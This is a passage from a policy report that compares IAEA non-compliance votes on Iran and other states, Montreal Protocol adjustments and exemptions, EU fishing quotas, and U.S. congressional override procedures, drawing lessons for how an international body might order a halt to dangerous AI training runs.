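On 9 September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites, but Iran took no steps to carry it out. On 20 November the Board passed another resolution demanding full cooperation, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement. Iran blamed the vote, but *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) notes that Iran had already declared the agreement void.

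A new war with Israel and the United States began on 28 February 2026. In June, the Board ordered Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it, according to Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026). Grossi reported on 1 September that Iran still refused to engage. On 9 September, the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, 454 days after the finding.

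| Date | Decision on Iran | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Finding of non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 February 2006 | Referral to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 12 June 2025 | Finding of non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | 2 |
| 20 November 2025 | Demand for full cooperation | 19 | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| 10 June 2026 | Order to declare uranium stocks | 21 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
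| 9 September 2026 | Referral to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | 1 |

All six resolutions had the support of more than half the Board, so they would have passed even if abstentions had counted as votes against. Support grew between June 2025 and September 2026, but the Board's membership changes every year, so the figures do not show how many governments changed their minds.

A referral had been under discussion since June 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*. War and negotiations probably caused much of the delay. The referral may also have seemed less urgent because the UN sanctions suspended under the 2015 deal came back into force in 2025.

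The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action by the Security Council unlikely, since Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto new measures. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, told AFP in a report carried by Gulf News that the referral was "an exercise in futility". He added that some saw it as a way to put legal pressure on Iran as well as economic and naval pressure.

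### Similar breaches, different responses

By October 2015 the IAEA's staff had reported eight states to the Board for breaking their safeguards agreements, and the Board had found six of them in non-compliance. The exceptions were South Korea and Egypt, whose cases came up while the Board was still undecided about Iran.

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium with lasers four years earlier. Inspectors then learned of other undeclared experiments, including work on separating plutonium in the early 1980s. ElBaradei called the failures to report them "a matter of serious concern". The Board passed no resolution, and its chair issued a summary noting that the quantities were small and that South Korea was cooperating. South Korea had lobbied in Washington against a referral to the Security Council because it did not want to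 be grouped with Iran and North Korea. The American ambassador told the Board that the violation was not worth reporting to the Council.

The IAEA discovered Egypt's undeclared work by reading scientific publications. Egypt had failed to report 67 kilograms of a uranium compound, fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10%, and experiments that continued until 2003. In February 2005 ElBaradei, himself an Egyptian, called the repeated failures "a matter of concern". The Board again responded only with a summary by the chair.

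Libya's breaches were far more serious. In December 2003 it announced that it was giving up its weapons programmes, and it admitted that it had tried for more than a decade to enrich uranium and had obtained designs for a nuclear weapon. In his report, ElBaradei used the word "breach", as he had in his reports on Iran. In March 2004 the Board found Libya in non-compliance but reported this to the Security Council "for information purposes only", and praised Libya for its cooperation. The Council's president welcomed Libya's decision to give up the programmes, and no new sanctions followed.

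In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in Syria that American intelligence believed was a nuclear reactor. Syria cleared the site, allowed the IAEA one visit in June 2008 and then refused further access. In May 2011 the Director General concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The Board found Syria in non-compliance the next month and reported it to the Security Council, nearly four years after the bombing.

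Cooperation explains part of this pattern. The Board was lenient towards South Korea, Egypt and Libya, which helped the inspectors, and stricter with Syria, which obstructed them. But cooperation does not explain why the Board found Libya in non-compliance and not South Korea or Egypt. The seriousness of Libya's breaches might explain it, although the Statute makes no exception for small breaches.

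Goldschmidt argues that South Korea and Egypt were plainly in non-compliance, although he accepts that neither case showed signs of military involvement or a policy of concealment. He thinks politics influenced the decision on South Korea. The country was taking part in talks about North Korea's weapons, and a finding against it would have been awkward while Iran, whose violations were much worse, had not been found in non-compliance. He wanted the Board to find both South Korea and Egypt in non-compliance and send their cases to the Security Council for information only.

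Goldschmidt also proposed that any special report on a single state should count as a report of non-compliance unless the Director General said otherwise. One objection is that the staff might then write fewer special reports and mention breaches only briefly in their annual review. Goldschmidt thinks this is unlikely because a cover-up that came to light later would destroy the IAEA's credibility.

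Findlay opposes making the process automatic. He argues that most cases are ambiguous and that applying any definition of non-compliance would cause disputes. ElBaradei thought the South Korean case proved the value of discretion. But the Libyan case suggests that the Board could have kept most of that discretion while being consistent about the facts, by calling each breach non-compliance and then deciding how severely to respond.

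### The charge of politicization

Iran objected to the 2006 referral, arguing that the inspectors themselves had never concluded that it was in non-compliance. Goldschmidt answers that the report on Libya did not use that word either, and that breaching an obligation to comply is the same as non-compliance.

Twenty years later Iran, Russia and China made a broader complaint. In a joint statement on 9 September 2026, they said the referral had no legal basis and could politicise "what should fundamentally remain a technical matter". Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, called the resolution a "political tool". An Iranian foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), denied any non-compliance and said the American and Israeli attacks had caused what the Board described as non-compliance. Iran's mission in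 Vienna also accused the IAEA's staff of "politically influenced reporting".

The four governments behind the resolutions (France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States) replied that they were only enforcing existing duties. Speaking for them, the American ambassador Wells Griffith said that the Board had to show that "safeguards obligations are not optional". Australia had made a similar argument before the 2025 finding. Biggs (2025), in *Agenda item 6(f): NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, told the Board that Iran had ignored repeated requests and cleaned up all four undeclared sites. He said that failing to act in such a clear case would undermine the Board's own role.

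Iran and its allies have a weak legal case, because the Statute required the Board to tell the Security Council once it had found non-compliance. The Board's 454-day wait before doing so is harder to defend than the referral. The attacks also cannot explain the original finding, which concerned Iran's conduct since 2019 and came the day before the first strikes.

Iran's argument is stronger against the resolutions that followed. Inspectors lost access to the damaged plants partly because of Israeli and American bombing, and Najafi said that fighting made safe access "materially impossible". The IAEA had maintained since August 2025 that a state could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. It had also asked Iran for written reports on its enriched uranium, and those reports did not require inspectors to enter a bombed building. Iran might answer that revealing where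 the uranium was would invite another strike.

Governments on both sides had interests in the outcome. The United States had attacked the sites it wanted the IAEA to inspect, while Russia and China are allies of Iran. These interests do not show whether the finding was correct. The IAEA's founders gave the final decision to a Board of states rather than the inspectors, so a vote by governments can never be purely technical.

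Findlay sees evidence of growing politicization in the Board's earlier votes. Support for findings of non-compliance fell from Iraq in 1991 to North Korea in 1993, Iran in 2005 and Syria in 2011. But there are only four cases, and they differed in the strength of the evidence as well as in the alliances involved. Iraq, for example, had just lost a war, and the Security Council had already ordered it to disarm. The 2025 finding against Iran also had slightly more support than the one against Syria.

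### What carries over to AI

A fast finding is of little use if a second political body has to approve the halt and has no deadline. In the example of the nine states, the AI company had six weeks of training left. A vote as quick as the Board's in June 2025 would have produced a finding a month before training ended. But if the order to stop had required another vote, and that vote had taken 454 days, the company would have finished the model and probably trained its successor.

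An AI agreement could deal with this by combining the finding and the halt in one vote, or by setting a date for the second vote. The draft agreement between the United States and China has no second body, but its vetoes create the same obstacle at an earlier stage.

Experts can also lose their access because of a vote. Iran ended the wider inspections immediately after the 2006 referral, and a government that expected to lose a vote on AI could shut a panel out of its companies' data centres. Article 19 of the safeguards agreements suggests a partial remedy: an AI halt trigger could apply when experts can no longer verify that a training run is safe, so that a company could not escape a finding by refusing tests. The political body would still have to vote for the halt, but the panel would not have to prove that a model it could not examine was dangerous.

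The Board is an imperfect comparison because it judges whether a state has broken its obligations and does not order anyone to stop using a technology. The NPT permits enrichment under safeguards, and the order for Iran to suspend it came from the Security Council. An AI model could reach a dangerous capability even if its developer had obeyed every rule. Governments might find it easier to vote for a finding that accused nobody of cheating. But they would also give up more by voting yes, because the vote would stop a training run at once, whereas neither of the Board's findings against Iran stopped any centrifuges.

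## Limits voted on expert advice: the Montreal Protocol and fishing quotas

The IAEA's Board votes on whether one state has broken its commitments. Governments can also vote on a general limit after experts advise them where to set it, which is closer to what an AI agreement would need for its computation thresholds. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, and the European Union's fishing quotas both use this form of ratification.

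### From an assessment to a binding limit

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer and cataracts. Three expert panels report to the members of the Montreal Protocol, called parties. One tracks the state of the ozone layer, and another studies the effects of the radiation. The third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), judges whether industry and farmers could manage without a chemical.

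*Article 2*, the treaty text published by the UN Environment Programme, explains in paragraph 9 how the parties can turn these assessments into a stricter limit. A government proposes an "adjustment", which the treaty's secretariat must send to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. The parties must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, they can vote, and the adjustment then needs the support of two thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries that vote and a majority of the developed countries that vote.

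If 110 developing and 40 developed countries vote, an adjustment needs 100 votes in all, including a majority of each group. Twenty developed countries could therefore block it even if every other country supported it, because the remaining 20 would be only half of their group. The original treaty had instead required the countries voting yes to account for at least half of the consumption of the chemicals. UNEP's *The London Amendment* (1990) replaced that condition with the separate majorities.

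An AI treaty could copy this by requiring separate majorities of the states that have frontier developers and the states that do not. But if only the United States and China were in the first group, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol appear never to have needed a vote to adjust it. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists changes agreed at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018, all apparently adopted by consensus. The voting rule may still have helped, since a government that expects to lose a vote has a reason to settle beforehand.

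An adjustment binds every party, including any that opposed it, without ratification. It normally takes effect six months after the UN formally notifies governments. The parties can use adjustments only for chemicals that the treaty already covers. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

Adjustments take effect much faster than amendments. The parties agreed on both in London on 29 June 1990. The adjustments entered into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), while the amendment took until August 1992. Some countries took much longer to ratify later amendments. By September 2007, only 132 of the 191 parties had ratified the one agreed in Beijing in 1999.

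Even an adjustment takes at least a year, because it requires six months of notice and six months of waiting. That is far too slow to stop a training run with six weeks left, but it might work for revising a general threshold. The parties would have to allow for technical progress during the delay. At the rate Scher and colleagues estimate, developers could reach the same capability with a third of the computation by the time a new threshold applied.

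### The 2007 decision on HCFCs

Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) are coolants and foam-making chemicals that replaced the more destructive CFCs. They still damage the ozone layer, and as of 2006 the schedule set by the parties to the Montreal Protocol required developed countries to phase them out by 2030 and developing countries by 2040.

TEAP recommended a faster phase-out in its contribution to the panels' 2006 assessment. Nine governments, including the United States, Brazil and Mauritius, then made six proposals to speed it up, which the notice rule required them to submit by mid-March 2007. Governments consulted informally in July, and their annual meeting opened in Montreal on 17 September.

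*Montreal Protocol MOP 19* (2007), a report by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, describes the week of talks that followed. Kuwait called a faster phase-out unrealistic because Asian cities were growing and alternative technologies were lacking. The European Community said that alternatives existed for most uses. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) could not fully settle the argument because it had not assessed how cost-effective the alternatives were.

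A smaller group negotiated behind closed doors from Tuesday to Friday, consulting TEAP and the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries for the extra costs of complying. Most of the bargaining concerned money and the baseline, the past level of use from which countries would measure their cuts. The United States wanted 2008 and 2009, but many developing countries preferred 2009 and 2010 or later. The developing countries got a later baseline in return for larger cuts. The group reached this compromise early Friday evening, 21 September, and the full meeting adopted it that night.

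UNEP's *Decision XIX/6* gives the new schedule. Developed countries had to cut HCFC use by 75% by 2010 and 90% by 2015, and end it by 2020. Developing countries had to freeze their use at the baseline in 2013, cut it by 10% by 2015, 35% by 2020 and 67.5% by 2025, and end it by 2030. Both groups could use small amounts for another ten years to service old equipment. The parties also agreed that the Multilateral Fund would be "stable and sufficient" to meet developing countries' agreed costs.

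Under the six-month rule, the adjustment could not take effect before late March 2008. The first new deadline for developed countries came in 2010, about four years after the assessment, and developing countries had until 2013. Producers therefore had time to change their equipment, but a company ordered to stop a training run would not have time to adapt.

The experts recommended going faster, but governments chose the dates and percentages, so it is hard to say exactly how closely they followed the advice. The baseline they chose also gave developing countries a reason to use more HCFCs in 2009 and 2010, because higher use in those years would raise their later limits. An AI agreement that based its limits on future levels of computation would give companies a similar reason to expand before the limits applied.

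### Exemptions for methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting. Millers and food companies also use it to fumigate buildings and stored goods. The parties agreed in 1997 that developed countries would stop producing and importing it by 2005, except for uses that the parties accepted as "critical". If they did not agree to exempt a use, the ban applied to it.

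A government that wants an exemption nominates a use and an amount, and judges for itself whether losing the chemical would significantly disrupt the market. A committee under TEAP then judges whether users have a technically and economically feasible alternative, whether they have done what they can to reduce the amount, and whether the country is working on substitutes. The parties make the final decision.

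For 2005, the first year of the ban, governments initially requested almost 17,000 tonnes. The parties could not agree on these requests in November 2003 and had to call the first extraordinary meeting in the treaty's history. In March 2004 they approved 8,942 tonnes for the United States, which had asked for about 10,000. Only 7,659 tonnes of this, equal to 30% of American use in 1991, could be newly produced gas. The rest had to come from existing stocks.

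The disagreement between governments and experts is clearest in the requests to use methyl bromide in 2006. In TEAP's *Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide* (2004), the committee divided each request into amounts it recommended, did not recommend or could not assess. A month later, in UNEP's *Decision XVI/2*, the parties approved almost exactly what the committee had recommended, but they also provisionally approved another 3,045 tonnes, nearly all of which the committee had rejected.

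| Tonnes of methyl bromide for 2006 | Nominated by governments | Recommended by the committee | Approved, November 2004 | Provisionally approved in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 15,292 | 11,745 | 11,743 | 3,045 |
| United States | 9,379 | 6,898 | 6,898 | 2,195 |
| Italy | 2,431 | 1,746 | 1,746 | 554 |
| Israel | 1,082 | 880 | 880 | 128 |

Together, the two approvals came to 97% of what governments had requested. The provisional American amount matches, to the kilogram, the amount the committee's report had listed as not recommended. TEAP later corrected that figure by about 12 tonnes in the Americans' favour. The parties also said they should give "particular consideration" to a government's request if the recommendation lacked technical and economic justification, which put part of the burden of proof on the experts.

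The provisional approvals expired before anyone could use them, because the parties met again on 1 July 2005 to settle the disputed amounts. The committee had reviewed these a second time, and some American requests shrank. The provisional figure for field-grown peppers had been 694 tonnes, but UNEP's *Critical use exemptions* (2005) lists 437. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Critical Use Exemption Information* gives the final American total for 2006 as 32% of the 1991 baseline, or about 8,200 tonnes. The United States therefore received roughly half of the disputed amount, although some of the increase may reflect new evidence rather than pressure.

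The exemptions weakened the ban without ending it. The American allowance fell every year, from 37% of the baseline in 2005 to 2.2% in 2013. Governments could be stricter than the parties required. In March 2004 the parties approved about 4,000 tonnes for members of the European Union in 2005. The European Commission allowed only 2,777 tonnes in its *Commission Decision* on that year's uses, because alternatives had become more common since the members made their requests.

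A similar procedure for AI would let governments nominate training runs for medicine or defence for exemption and ask a technical panel whether a smaller or existing model would do. The methyl bromide case suggests that the panel's advice would reduce the requests, but the government with the largest industry would still get most of what it wanted. Some of the treaty drafts discussed earlier already contain such exemptions.

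### Why American courts would not enforce the parties' decisions

The parties had agreed that governments would allow new production under the exemptions only if existing stocks were insufficient, and only after taking all feasible steps to reduce use. EPA nevertheless allowed the full 7,659 tonnes of new production for 2005. It kept the size of the national stockpile secret and let non-critical users draw on it. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued EPA.

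In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit thought the stockpile was probably at least as large as the whole American exemption for 2005. It also accepted that the rule could harm NRDC's members, since the extra radiation would probably give two to four of them skin cancer. NRDC still lost, because the court held that decisions by the parties to the Protocol were not "law" that American courts could enforce.

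The court worried that if decisions made at a treaty's annual meeting were binding law in the United States, Congress would have violated the Constitution by either handing its lawmaking power to an international body or allowing changes to a treaty without the Senate's consent. The judges preferred to read the Protocol as "an ongoing international political commitment". They compared it to a hypothetical treaty with France and Germany to save fuel, and said that if officials from the three countries later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, nobody would think American traffic law had changed.

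The treaty's wording and the parties' behaviour supported this reading. The Protocol provides only that the parties will agree on critical uses later, which the court called an "agreement to agree". The other parties had not used the treaty's non-compliance procedure against the United States. The court rejected a second challenge in January 2008, according to Wiley Rein (2008), the manufacturers' law firm.

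Adjustments have a stronger legal position than these decisions. Congress defined the Protocol to include adjustments in the Clean Air Act, which carries out the treaty in the United States, so a rule that contradicted one could violate American law. The court did not decide whether Congress may accept future adjustments in advance, and its constitutional concern might apply to them too. Congress also limited its commitment on methyl bromide by telling EPA not to go beyond the treaty's phase-out schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998.

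If the governing body of an AI treaty ordered an American company to stop training and the company refused, the United States might be violating its international obligations. A court that followed the 2006 ruling would still not enforce the order at the request of a rival company or a citizens' group. An American agency would need authority from an American law to stop the run, and the company could challenge the agency for lacking that authority.

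Congress could pass a law requiring an agency to halt a run whenever the treaty body ordered it. That would address the court's main objection to NRDC's claim but raise the constitutional one. A safer law would have the agency make its own finding and use the international one as evidence. This would add a second decision, which could take time and could differ from the first.

The ruling has limits. It concerned the details of exemptions, not an order to stop something, and the court said the president could still make agreements that bind the executive branch within existing law. One of the three judges, Harry Edwards, wrote separately to stress how narrow it was. He left open whether American courts would have to follow an international tribunal whose judgments the United States had agreed to accept. The Supreme Court largely ruled that out in 2008, when it held in *Medellín v. Texas*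 that a judgment of the International Court of Justice was not enforceable in American courts without a law from Congress.

### Fishing quotas in the European Union

The European Union sets total allowable catches for most of its important fisheries. These are yearly limits on the tonnes of a species that boats may take from an area. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body, recommends limits that would allow the largest sustainable catch. The European Commission consults fishing and environmental groups, negotiates over shared stocks with neighbours such as Norway, and proposes limits. Fisheries ministers then set the final limits in three days of closed talks each year.

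*Landing the blame* (Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues, 2016) measured how far ministers departed from the advice. It collected about 3,000 decisions on 47 species from 2001 to 2015 and could compare about half of the decisions with advice from ICES. It added up the tonnes by which limits exceeded the advice and divided the sum by the total ICES had recommended, so large fisheries counted for more than small ones. It counted a limit below the advice as an excess of zero, since protecting one species too much does not necessarily help another to recover.

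On average, ministers set limits 20% above the advice, or about 471,000 tonnes a year. The excess fell from 33% in 2001 to 7% in 2015, but the share of limits above the advice stayed at about seven in ten. Six groups of fish, including mackerel, herring and cod, accounted for about 80% of the excess tonnage.

Spain and Portugal received quotas 37% above the advice, compared with 10% for Finland. The countries that ICES advised to make the deepest cuts tended to have the largest excess. This fits the idea that ministers resist advice most when it is hard to follow, but the relationship is partly circular because Carpenter and colleagues measured the advised cuts against the previous year's quotas. A country whose quota already exceeded the advice would automatically face a larger cut.

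The numbers also depend on estimates, because the areas ICES advises on do not always match the areas for which ministers set limits, and the Commission did not explain how it converts one into the other. Carpenter and Kleinjans worked at the New Economics Foundation, which campaigns for limits that follow the advice. But the steep fall in the excess does not obviously help that campaign, and earlier studies had found departures from the advice of a similar size.

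More recent figures are incomplete. For 2016, the year after the study ends, LSE's *Progress on overfishing is at risk* (2016) put Ireland's quotas 26% above the advice and Spain's 24%. The Commission counted 36 stocks with sustainable limits that year, the same number as in 2015, although EU law required sustainable fishing of all stocks by 2020. Carpenter's *Landing the Blame* (2020), the last of the foundation's yearly briefings, still found ministers "consistently setting fishing limits above scientific advice".

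Ministers have an obvious motive to resist cuts, because a cut costs their own fishing industry money that year, while the larger fish stock comes later and partly benefits other countries. John Gummer, a former British fisheries minister whom Carpenter and colleagues quote, said the arguments were "not about conservation, unless of course you are arguing about another country". A halt to AI training would divide costs and benefits in much the same way.

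### States that exempt themselves

An EU member that loses the vote on a quota must still respect it. Many international fisheries organisations are weaker because they have an objection procedure. After the organisation votes to adopt a limit, any member that objects in writing before a deadline is not bound by it. Unlike a methyl bromide exemption, an objection does not require the consent of the other parties. Norway used such a procedure to stay outside the moratorium on commercial whaling.

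One of the best-known cases arose in the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO), which manages fishing off Canada's east coast. For 1995 it set a limit of 27,000 tonnes for Greenland halibut, also called turbot, and allotted 3,400 tonnes to the European Union. The EU objected in early March and set its own quota of 18,630 tonnes, more than five times its NAFO share. On 9 March Canadian officers seized a Spanish trawler, the Estai, in international waters. Canada and the EU settled the dispute in April with a new division of the catch and stricter inspections.

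NAFO later revised its convention so that an objecting member must explain its reasons and say what it will do instead, and other members can ask for a panel to review the objection. These changes make objecting harder, but members keep the right to do so.

States are more willing to join an agreement if they can object to limits they find intolerable, but this right makes the limits less valuable to everyone else. In fisheries, an objection may be tolerable if the objecting state has a small fleet. In an AI agreement, the state most likely to object would be the one whose company was about to exceed the limit. If the United States objected to a lower computation threshold, the threshold would still legally bind China, but China would probably object promptly too. Between two rivals, a right to object would therefore have much the same effect as the vetoes in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

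### Why the advice carried more weight on ozone

The parties to the Montreal Protocol brought the end of HCFCs forward by ten years on their experts' advice, whereas EU ministers exceeded scientific limits on fishing year after year. The two differed less when experts recommended specific amounts. The United States eventually received almost a fifth more methyl bromide for 2006 than the committee had first recommended, which is close to the average excess in EU fisheries. But by 2007 the EU delegation said that the parties' decision on methyl bromide followed the committee's recommendations, while ministers were still setting most fishing limits above scientific advice.

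The availability of substitutes is probably the most important reason. Another chemical can cool a refrigerator, but a fishing crew cannot replace cod with a harmless equivalent. The methyl bromide dispute supports this explanation, because the same treaty and panel met much more resistance where users doubted the alternatives. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), which advises the US Congress, chemical companies did not foresee effective substitutes for all uses in the near term. The committee thought that alternatives existed for most uses. But a substitute that works in a trial may still be illegal in one state, too expensive for a farmer or unfamiliar to the people who would have to use it.

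For AI, this condition holds only in part. A hospital or an office may be able to use an existing model or a specialised system instead of a more powerful general one. But if the trigger is a capability such as automated AI research, the dangerous feature is also the one the developer wants. A real substitute would exist only if researchers found a way to build reliably controllable models with similar benefits.

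Money also mattered. By 2007, governments had pledged more than $2 billion to the Multilateral Fund, and Brazil and Argentina wanted a legal link between the faster phase-out and the funding. China spoke of difficult economic consequences but promised to meet the targets. A fund could similarly give countries without frontier companies a reason to support an AI halt, for example by paying for access to existing models. It would be less useful against the main opposition, the United States and China, because they would be giving up a strategic advantage as well as income, and neither is likely to sell that advantage to the other.

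Only a few companies do frontier AI training, and methyl bromide also had few producers. A single industry group's members produced and imported all the methyl bromide in the United States, according to Wiley Rein (2006), which also represented them in the first case. Regulators can watch a few factories more easily than thousands of fishing boats, but a few companies can also organise more easily against a limit. The methyl bromide producers joined the lawsuit on EPA's side, and the users' own government asked for exemptions for them, though they were far more numerous than the producers.

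TEAP and its committees also include experts employed by companies, who know whether an alternative works in a factory or a field. This makes it harder for an industry to claim that a change is impossible when its own engineers have said otherwise. Their ties to industry can also bias the advice. Members of the methyl bromide committee had to disclose their involvement in the 2004 requests, and the committee barred a few of them from reviewing particular requests.

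An AI panel would need company experts even more, because so much knowledge about frontier models is inside the companies. But their conflicts of interest would be harder to manage, because a halt would hurt engineers from the company under review and benefit engineers from its rivals. If the panel excluded both, it might lose the people best able to understand the tests.

Another difference is that TEAP's experts tell governments what users can do without, which is what a minister facing an angry industry most needs to know. ICES tells ministers how many fish can be caught without depleting stocks, and a separate committee studies the economic effects. A panel that found a model dangerous would be in the same position as ICES. It might persuade more governments if it also stated which uses could continue with existing models, how long a halt was likely to last and what would have to change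 before training could resume.

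## Findings that stand unless politicians vote them down

Under an override design, governments that oppose acting on a finding have to find the votes to block it, whereas at the IAEA and under the Montreal Protocol, governments that want action have to find the votes for it.

The choice between ratification and override can make a large difference even when ministers' opinions are the same. Suppose that each of the nine ministers in the earlier example, where a decision needs five votes, independently has a 40% chance of supporting a halt, a 30% chance of opposing it and a 30% chance of abstaining. Under ratification, the halt goes ahead only if at least five ministers support it, which happens about 27% of the time. Under override, it stands unless at least five oppose it, so it stands about 90% of the time. Real ministers influence one another, which would change the figures but not the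 direction of the difference.

Opponents of a finding also have to draft a motion, get it onto an agenda before the deadline and persuade their allies to turn up. The US Congress has the longest experience with this kind of vote, and its original procedure made overriding easy.

### The one-house veto

From the 1930s onwards, Congress gave agencies wide powers but kept the right to cancel their actions. Many laws contained a one-house veto, which let either the House of Representatives or the Senate cancel an agency's decision by a simple majority, without the agreement of the other chamber or the president.

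The U.S. Supreme Court's *INS v. Chadha* (1983) ended this practice. Jagdish Rai Chadha, a student born in Kenya, had stayed in the United States after his visa expired. In 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation because it would cause him extreme hardship. The law let either chamber of Congress reverse such a decision, and in December 1975 the House did so for Chadha and five other people, without debate or a recorded vote.

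Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that the House had changed Chadha's legal rights, which amounted to making law. Under the Constitution, both chambers must pass a bill and present it to the president, who may veto it. The House's vote was invalid because it had acted without the Senate and had not presented its decision to the president.

Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the U.S. Supreme Court's result but wanted a narrower ruling, because Congress had put the veto into hundreds of laws. He objected that the House had acted like a court by deciding whether one person met the legal criteria without giving him a court's protections. A House vote on one company's training run would raise a similar concern. Justice Byron White, who dissented, thought the ruling left Congress with a bad choice between giving agencies power without keeping a check on it and trying to write every detail into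 law itself.

The ruling made overriding a decision much harder. Previously, 218 representatives could cancel one alone. Now they also need 51 senators (or 50 and the vice president) and the president's signature. If the president vetoes the cancellation, they need two thirds of each chamber (290 representatives and 67 senators). These counts assume that every member votes.

*Chadha* does not bind other countries or a treaty council. In Britain, either house of Parliament can annul many kinds of regulation within forty days. The House of Commons annulled one in 1979 and then none for at least four decades, so politicians may not use the power even when the threshold is low.

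### The Congressional Review Act

In 1996 Congress passed the Congressional Review Act (CRA), which created a veto that satisfies *Chadha* and covers almost every new federal rule. Cramer (2026), a senator who defends the law, quotes its sponsors' explanation that rules can differ surprisingly from what Congress or the public expected.

An agency must send each rule to both chambers and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. A major rule, such as one that affects the economy by $100 million a year or more, normally cannot take effect for at least 60 days. The president can waive this wait in an emergency.

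Members of Congress have 60 days to introduce a resolution of disapproval, not counting long recesses. In the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to end debate, the resolution follows a fast-track procedure. Thirty senators can force it out of committee, debate lasts at most ten hours, nobody can amend it, and a simple majority passes it. The fast track expires if the Senate does not vote within 60 session days. The House has no special procedure, but its majority can usually bring up a resolution when it wants to.

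The resolution then goes to the president. If it becomes law, the rule is void, and the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a law allowing it. If Congress adjourns for the year before its 60 days end, the next session gets a full new period, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025*.

By March 2025, agencies had issued more than 109,000 rules under this system and members of Congress had introduced over 500 resolutions to overturn them, according to Ballotpedia's *Congressional Review Act*. Only twenty resolutions had become law before 2025, about one for every 5,000 rules. The yearly figures below come mainly from Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*.

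| Year | Resolutions that became law | Political situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 0 | Democratic president, Republican Congress |
| 2001 | 1 | New Republican president |
| 2002–2016 | 0 | Five vetoes by President Obama |
| 2017 | 15 | New Republican president and Republican Congress |
| 2018 | 1 | Same president and Congress |
| 2019–2020 | 0 | One veto by President Trump |
| 2021 | 3 | New Democratic president and Democratic Congress |
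| 2022–2024 | 0 | Eleven vetoes by President Biden |
| 2025 | 22 | New Republican president and Republican Congress |
| 2026, to early December | At least 1 | Same president and Congress |

### Why overrides follow elections

Presidents rarely sign a resolution against a rule from their own administration. According to the American Action Forum, a conservative research group, overrides therefore usually succeed only after the White House changes parties and the new president's party controls Congress. The extra review period lets the new Congress vote on rules from the old administration's last months. Of the 42 resolutions that became law by the end of 2025, Trump signed 38.

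If a halt on AI training followed the Congressional Review Act (CRA) procedure, a halt that began in October of an election year might last until January and then be overturned, even though the evidence about the model had not changed. A halt that began in a president's first year would be much less likely to be overturned. The CRA gives voters some control over agencies through elections, but it is a poor way to catch an expert's mistake quickly.

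The 60-day time limit has also weakened. Agencies do not usually send Congress documents they regard as guidance or individual decisions, so the 60 days never start. Members can ask GAO whether such a document was really a rule, and if GAO says yes, the period for disapproval opens years later. Congress first used this route in 2018, to cancel a 2013 bulletin on car loans. In 2025 it cancelled an April 2022 plan for land in Alaska's National Petroleum Reserve (Jones and Revesz 2026, table in *Congressional Review Act Resolutions Signed in 2025*).

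In April 2026 Congress used the same route to cancel a measure close to a halt, the Interior Department's twenty-year ban on new mining on about 225,000 acres of national forest in Minnesota. The Senate voted 50 to 49 to cancel the ban more than three years after the department imposed it, as Bloomberg Government's *Mining Ban Near Minnesota Wilderness Area Repealed by Senate* (2026) reported, and Trump signed the resolution on 27 April. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) warns that agencies can protect themselves only by notifying Congress of such decisions when they make them. An AI law with an override period should likewise fix the period's start date, perhaps by having the panel publish each finding in an official register.

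Delay can save a rule even when its opponents have enough votes to overturn it. In March 2026, two Utah Republicans introduced resolutions in Congress to overturn the management plan for the Grand Staircase-Escalante monument. Their party controlled both chambers, but the Senate did not vote before its June deadline. E&E News' *Congress out of time to roll back Biden-era monument plans* could not establish why the party's leaders had not scheduled a vote. If the plan had required ratification by Congress, missing the deadline would have blocked it.

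Congress could use the CRA to overturn an AI halt only if the halt were a general rule, not an order that decides a single case. A lower computation threshold for all developers would probably be a rule, while an instruction to one company to stop one training run would probably be an order. An agency could therefore avoid a CRA override by halting companies one at a time.

A government that dislikes an order can try to relabel it as a rule, which Congress can cancel under the Congressional Review Act (CRA). For decades EPA classified its permissions for California to set stricter pollution standards as orders. In 2025 GAO and the Senate's adviser on procedure concluded that three of them did not qualify for the CRA, but Congress cancelled them anyway. In June 2026 EPA reclassified four more as rules, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging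 Trump Administration’s Attack* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). A federal judge blocked the change in September and accused the agency of "mind-numbing word calisthenics" (Mindock, *A federal judge just suggested that EPA’s Zeldin may have misled Congress*, 2026).

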